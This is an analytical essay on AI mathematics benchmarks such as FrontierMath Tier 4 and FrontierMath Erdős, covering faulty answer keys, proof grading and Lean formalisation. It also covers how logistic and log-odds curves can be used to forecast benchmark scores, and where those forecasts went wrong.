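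Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. By the same calculation, the correction alone could have raised the score to at most 71%, so if the figures are right, GPT-5.5 solved almost every problem that Epoch AI had repaired, or had a luckier run. The post also reports that the ranking of models stayed much the same. A faulty test can therefore still show which model is best while being badly misleading about how close the models are to solving every problem.

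### Right answers without proofs

Errors in answer keys make scores too low, but marking only final answers can make them too high. FrontierMath gives no credit for reasoning and lets models run code, so a model can reach a right answer by calculating small cases, spotting a pattern and guessing how it continues.

Such guesses sometimes fail. When every pair of points on a circle is connected by a straight line, two points divide the disc into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. A solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling will answer 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. The same kind of guess would earn full marks on a problem where the pattern does continue. A mathematician needs a proof to know whether it does.

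A developer's access to the answers could also raise its model's score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those that Epoch AI held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back problems. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are not good evidence that OpenAI's access raised the score.

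In March 2025, leading models scored under 5% when human judges marked their proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, although similar models did well on competition problems that required only a number. A forecast of Olympiad results based on final-answer benchmarks would therefore have been far too optimistic.

That gap closed quickly. In July 2025, two companies' models reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Olympiad, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, while the best open model scored 44.6%. Intelligibberish is a minor site, and it describes the result as valid proofs for 95% of the problems, which is impossible for a single attempt at a contest with six problems. The figure is presumably a share of the available points. A forecaster who had taken the March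 2025 result as proof of a lasting weakness would have been much too cautious by July.

Most benchmarks avoid marking proofs because it is expensive. Howlett reports that the organisers of the second First Proof batch brought paid experts to Harvard for two days to do a job that normally takes a journal half a year or more. Whether a proof needed only minor revisions was sometimes a close call, so the final scores depended partly on judgement. The blog post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* cites the financier Alexander Gerko, who thinks there are already too few mathematicians to work through the results that AI produces.

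Lean checks formal proofs automatically, so systems can't score by guessing and nobody has to mark the proofs. The risk of error moves from the answer key to the formal statement of the problem. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI took the formal statements of 50 problems from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18. Its staff are not Lean experts and warn that some statements may contain mistakes. A wrong answer key almost always lowers a system's score, but a wrong formal statement can either make a problem impossible or give a system credit for proving something much easier than the original conjecture.

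### What a saturated test permits one to claim

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". If this refers to the 41 private problems, the model solved 40. That is impressive, but it shows only that Astra will nearly always find the right final answer to a problem of this kind, which specialists wrote and can answer themselves.

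The 98% score is good evidence that Epoch AI's correction of Tier 4 worked, because a system can hardly score that high unless nearly all the official answers are right.

With only 41 problems, a score of 98% is less precise than it looks. A system with a true success rate of 87% on such problems would have about a one-in-forty chance of solving at least 40 of the 41. The test can also no longer separate the best systems, because one that solved all 41 might be slightly better than Astra, much better, or just luckier. Since the record is already above 95%, a forecast that it will be above 95% a year later is certain to succeed and shows no skill.

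A saturated test also doesn't show that a system can do research. Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but only 3% on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Some of the difference comes from the Lean requirement and the limited budget, but the tasks also differ in kind. Someone already knew how to solve every Tier 4 problem, and the problem writers had to choose ones with a definite answer that a computer could check. Phan and colleagues similarly say that a high score on HLE would be evidence of expert-level performance on closed questions but not of the ability to do research independently.

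According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Burnham argued in May 2026 that designers of future tests would no longer be able to combine four properties: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and being easier for human experts than for AI. FrontierMath Erdős lacks the last property, because no human expert had solved its problems either.

### Did the scores mean anything?

Despite these objections, there is a good argument for trusting benchmarks. The record on Tier 4 rose from 18.8% to 98% between December 2025 and September 2026, and in the same months AI systems began to solve well-known open problems, starting with the unit distance conjecture in May. Guessing and quirks of the test alone would not explain why the two coincided.

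The ranking of the models supports the same conclusion. The two solved problems are little evidence on their own, but they came from Astra, which also had the highest score on Tier 4. No other model scored above zero on FrontierMath Erdős, not even Claude Fable 5, which Digital Applied lists at 88% on Tier 4.

Mathematicians also began to report using AI more often. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, so actual use probably grew less than sixfold. But so many probably would not have started to credit it if the models had only become better at exam questions.

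This answer is convincing about the direction of progress but less helpful on timing. No Tier 4 score corresponds to the ability to solve a particular open problem, so nobody could have derived a date for the unit distance proof from the benchmark. The faulty answer keys made timing even harder to judge. When OpenAI announced the proof on 20 May, the published score available to traders was 38%, which made most research-level problems seem still out of reach. Without the faulty problems, the same 18 solutions would have given a score of up to 62%.

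## Extrapolating a score: what the curves can and cannot tell

Benchmark scores cannot be used to predict when a particular proof will be found, but they may help with the easier task of predicting a test's best score a few months ahead, for example after it has risen from 5% to 48%. The usual method is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it. On FrontierMath, this gives a forecast that is far too high for 2025 and one that is much too low for Tier 4 in 2026, though allowing for the faulty problems removes most of the Tier 4 error.

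### The logistic curve

Scores usually stay near zero while a test is too hard, climb quickly for a while and then flatten out near the top. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

s(t) = c / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the score at time t, and three parameters determine the shape:

- c is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never quite reaches.
- t₀ is the midpoint, the time at which the score is half of c and rises fastest.
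- k is the growth rate. A larger k makes the climb steeper.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(s/(c − s)) = k(t − t₀). If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is the log-odds of the score, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope k. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%, so a rise from 88% to 95% is as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 73%.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, and the score is approximately c·exp(−kt₀)·exp(kt). A forecaster can therefore estimate k and the product c·exp(−kt₀) from early scores, but not c and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling c and moving the midpoint t₀ later by (ln 2)/k leaves the early scores almost unchanged. The two curves below both have k = 3 per year.

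| Time since the first test | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at 18 months | Ceiling 50%, midpoint at about 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 months | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 6 months | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 18 months | 50% | 33% |
| 30 months | 95% | 49% |

After six months the curves are 0.2 percentage points apart, less than one problem on a 290-problem test. A one-year forecast made at that point would be 50% using one curve and 33% using the other, and no one could tell from the data which was right.

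In practice k is uncertain too, because there are few early scores and each is noisy. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) deals with the same problem when it predicts AI agents' scores after 6 to 12 hours of work from their scores after 2 and 4 hours. To fit curves to two scores, it borrows a typical slope or ceiling from other tasks in the same category. A forecaster with two early scores on a new benchmark has to borrow from older benchmarks in the same way, and her forecast will depend on which ones she picks.

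Even people who study a test closely can disagree about its ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumed a maximum of 1.67 for RE-Bench, while Epoch AI calculated 1.82 and Binksmith and colleagues put it at around 2.0.

### FrontierMath in 2025

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% in about a month, when OpenAI announced o3, and then to 40.7% over the following year. In log-odds, it gained 2.7 in the first month and 0.8 in the next twelve.

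Using log-odds would not have helped the respondents who over-reacted to o3, because the mistake was to infer a rate from a single jump. If the first month's pace in log-odds had continued for one more month, the score would have reached 83%. Even a cautious forecaster who spread another log-odds gain of 2.7 over the whole of 2025 would have predicted 83% for December, twice the actual result. Extrapolating in percentage points works no better, since a rise of 22 points a month reaches 100% by April.

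The month was also a poor measure of how fast AI was improving, because it was only the time between the first published FrontierMath scores and OpenAI's announcement. Developing o3 took longer. If the benchmark had come out a year earlier, the same jump would have appeared to take more than a year.

The sizes of the two gains are uncertain, but the second is smaller than the first in every version of the calculation. OpenAI measured o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch AI later used 290 and says that OpenAI may have used more computing power. Using Epoch AI's own score for o3, 18.7%, the gains are 2.4 and 1.1. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out, so some of the year's rise may reflect longer attempts. If faulty problems limited the score to 57%, the gains are 3.0 and 1.2.

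Extrapolating in log-odds would also have made the forecast for Humanity's Last Exam worse. A straight line in percentage points through the official scores from January and August 2025 came within two points of the dashboard's 38.3%, while a straight line in log-odds reaches 46% by the end of December.

### Tier 4 in 2025 and 2026

| When | Best score on Tier 4 | System | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
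| July 2025 | About 5% | Best at launch | −2.9 |
| End of December 2025 | 18.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | −1.5 |
| January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | −0.5 |
| May 2026 | 48% | Google's AI co-mathematician | −0.1 |
| June 2026 (corrected problems) | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | 2.0 |
| September 2026 (corrected problems) | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | 3.7 |

Extrapolating the score in log-odds worked well on Tier 4 until May. The log-odds rose by roughly 0.27 a month from July to December and by 0.31 a month from December to May. Extending the 2025 line would have given a forecast of a little over 40% for May, not far below the actual 48%.

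From July to May the log-odds rose by 2.86, or 0.29 a month. Four more months at that pace would add 1.15, raising the log-odds from −0.08 to 1.07, which gives a forecast of 74% for September. The actual score was 97.6%. The log-odds had risen by 3.8 in four months, more than three times as fast as before.

However, the scores in the table are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 31%, by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with their usual set-up. The system that scored 48% had no limit on computing, and OpenAI announced Astra's result itself. Log-odds also magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. If Astra had solved 39 of the 41 private problems instead of 40, its log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, a difference equal to two and a half months of the earlier progress.

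The June correction of the problems matters most. Digital Applied lists Google's system at 48% on the old problems and about 75.6% on the corrected ones, but it takes these figures from different sources and warns that the comparison is rough. If the figures are right, the correction explains more than half of the rise from 48% to 97.6% in percentage points and about a third of it in log-odds. At the earlier monthly pace, a score of 75.6% would rise to 91% in September.

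Including the ceiling in the formula gives an even better forecast. If only 62% of the old problems could earn credit, the scores of 5% and 48% were 8% and 77% of the attainable maximum. A line through those two values reaches 94% in September, or 38 to 39 of 41 problems, and Astra solved 40. Most of the error therefore came from wrongly assuming that a score of 100% was possible on the old problems. Progress may still have sped up over the summer, but a difference of one or two problems is weak evidence for that.

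At the pace of the previous ten months, the single-model record would rise from 38% to about 84% by the end of the year. Even though it assumed the wrong ceiling, this extrapolation was more accurate than the traders on Manifold, whose median forecast in May was about 68%.

### Why scores rise unevenly

New training methods can change the pace of progress within months. Pimpale and colleagues based their curves mostly on models that had improved mainly because developers trained them on more text with more computing power. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also learned to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their curves left this out and might therefore be too cautious.

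The score also depends on how much work a system may do on each question and on the software around the model. In the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files, and 62.2% with the best public set-up for that model. Without any change to the model, the score rose by 1.2 in log-odds, more than the record on this benchmark rose in all of 2025.

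Secrecy about unreleased models also makes progress look more sudden than it is. A forecaster working just before a release starts from an outdated score, and one working just after it may mistake several months of work for a few weeks' progress.

Developers also work harder on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's analyst notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that several Claude models did better on this benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A company that changes its priorities can speed up or slow down progress on one test without much change in its models' overall ability.

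OpenAI's access to some Tier 4 problems probably did not cause the jumps in scores on that tier. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had held back, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro later also did better on the held-back problems.

A score can also jump because many problems are about equally difficult. If 30 of 41 problems need roughly the same level of skill, a model that reaches this level will solve most of them at once. The score may then rise more slowly if the other 11 are much harder.

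GPT-5.2 Pro raised the best score on Tier 4 from 19% to 31%, largely by solving problems that different models had already solved. Before its run, AI models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems, but no single model had solved more than nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, plus four others.

The share of problems that any model has ever solved can hint at the next record. The share was 27% before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, and the next record was 31%. After the run it was 35%, and the next record was 38%. But on SWE-bench Verified the share was 87% when the best score was still about 81%, so the share does not show when a single model will catch up.

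### Tests of extrapolation on later models

Several research groups have fitted curves to the scores of some models and checked the predictions on others. David Owen did this with BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Pimpale and colleagues, he found that the computing used in training predicted the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. A single exam score is therefore harder to forecast than an average over many tasks.

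In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto predicted how strong models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on simpler benchmarks. They first reduced each model's scores on the simpler benchmarks to three numbers, which preserved about 97% of the variation between models. Then they fitted S-shaped curves to 47 weaker models and tested the curves on 30 stronger ones. They published the curves in May 2024 and checked them in September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

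The predictions were accurate, much more so than those based on training compute alone, even for some abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly. But a forecaster can't get a date from this method, because it needs a new model's scores on the simpler benchmarks, which are available only after the model is built. Ruan and colleagues also let the curve's ceiling vary only between 0.8 and 1, and it came out as 1 in most cases, so they did not have to infer a low ceiling like FrontierMath's from early scores.

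Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain one reason scores are less predictable than a model's underlying improvement. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. As training compute increases, the probability that a model assigns to the right answer usually rises smoothly. But the model gets the point only if that probability is higher than the probability it assigns to each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% and the best wrong option 8%, and a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it assigns twice the probability to the right answer.

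Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they measured that probability relative to the listed options, and it was lower still when they marked answers right or wrong. FrontierMath has no answer options, so the effect of comparing against them does not apply there. But it gives no credit for a nearly correct solution, so a model can improve for a long time before its score changes.

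#### Forecasts by date

Pimpale and colleagues come closest to testing a one-year forecast. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to the older models and testing it on newer ones. The best method predicted a measure of general ability from the release date, then predicted the score from that measure. Its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.2 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 points for a curve that predicted the score directly from the date. Some of the tests looked only two months ahead, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors are after a year.

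In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026, using a version of the best method that relied on users' ratings of chatbots. These forecasts can now be compared with the results at the end of 2025 and with the medians from AI Digest's survey.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
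| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve and the respondents made similar errors on the first two benchmarks, but the respondents did much better on RE-Bench. That comparison puts the curve at a slight disadvantage, because Pimpale and colleagues had only scores from set-ups that nobody had worked hard to improve, and they said their RE-Bench forecast might be too low. Their 95% interval for when AI would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside it, but an interval of almost eight years is little help in planning for next year.

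#### Newer studies

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best scores for a given amount of training compute stay the same over time. They fitted S-shaped curves so that 98% of the models in one period scored below them, then checked models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. The clearest exception was a set of hard problems from MATH, where more of the newer models than expected scored above the curve.

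Old curves were most clearly too cautious in mathematics, which matches the record of human forecasters. But Zhang and colleagues tested the curves on openly available models, only one period ahead, and only at amounts of compute that already appeared in the older data. Next year's largest model may use more compute than that, so the test doesn't show how well a curve would predict its score.

Patterns found among weaker models can also fail to hold for stronger ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) examines methods that estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a small share of its questions. When the methods were trained on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and then used to estimate the scores of the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging each model's scores on a random sample of questions.

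Forecasters also cannot reliably predict a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line through 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation is fairly strong, at 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points in either direction. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted range on GPQA Diamond is 71% to 104%, which goes past the maximum score because the fitted line is not capped at 100%.

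### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and its best score has recently risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is larger when the questions are more alike in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. They estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their original scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

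If capability keeps rising in a straight line, this formula becomes the logistic curve from the start of this section. The ceiling is 100%, the growth rate k is 0.55α per year, and the midpoint t₀ is the date C reaches D. A forecaster can therefore use the index to see how fast models are improving in general, but she still needs α and D for the benchmark she is forecasting.

The curve's parameters are hardest to estimate for new, difficult tests. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty (D) of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat, early part of the curve. An error of 0.2 units in D, about the gap between the best model and the tenth best, moves the curve's midpoint by more than four months. If the estimated difficulty is too high, the forecast is too cautious because it puts the date too late.

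The index is steady partly because it averages over many tests, so a jump on one can offset slow progress on another. This fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to predict than individual tasks. Translating the average into the length of task AI can complete makes the forecast less certain. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and estimated that AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

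The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem, not a benchmark with many questions, and before November 2026 every attempt to prove it had failed. Those failures show only that it was too hard for the models that had tried, not whether it was just out of reach or decades away. The same steady index was therefore compatible with a proof in 2026 or in 2050.

### Making a better forecast

A forecaster can start by looking at how much the log-odds of the best score rose on earlier tests in about a year.

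| Test and period | Start | End | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, August 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 2.6 |
| MATH, June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 40.7% | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 62% | 80.9% | 1.0 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 45% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 to February 2026 | 9.1% | 38.3% | 1.8 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
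| FrontierMath Tier 4, December 2025 to September 2026 | 18.8% | 97.6% | 5.2 |

Apart from Tier 4, where the correction inflated the gain, the gains range from 0.8 to 2.6. A gain in that range would raise a best score of 30% to between 49% and 85% a year later. A forecaster needs a reason to give a narrower range, such as knowledge of an upcoming model. At the end of 2024, a forecaster who had only the two MATH gains and o3's 24% would have given a range of 42% to 81% for FrontierMath, and even that wide range would have just missed the actual 40.7%.

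A forecaster should also write down which version of the test and which rules she means. At the end of 2024, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 62% or 71.7%, depending on the rules. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the higher score, set by o3, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Epoch AI notes that the organisers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a forecast from that January and a score from that December refer to partly different tests.

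The ceiling deserves its own estimate, and the information needed is sometimes public. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that about a third of FrontierMath's problems seemed faulty. A forecaster who then assumed a ceiling of two-thirds for the old Tier 4 scores, and used the same line in log-odds, would have predicted 91% on the corrected problems for September instead of 74%.

A forecaster can give a sudden jump in the score its own probability instead of adjusting the whole curve to allow for it. Suppose the best score is 30% and she wants to forecast whether it will pass 85% within a year. She thinks the chance is 5% in an ordinary year and 60% if a new method or a much stronger model arrives, which she thinks is 20% likely. Her forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, about three times the 5% she would have given without considering a jump.

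The 20% is a judgement, and past cases are only a rough guide to it. Two of the eight gains in the table were above 2.5, but people write more about tests with surprising results, so the true share may be less than a quarter. A single open problem has no earlier score to extend, so the whole forecast depends on a judgement of this kind.
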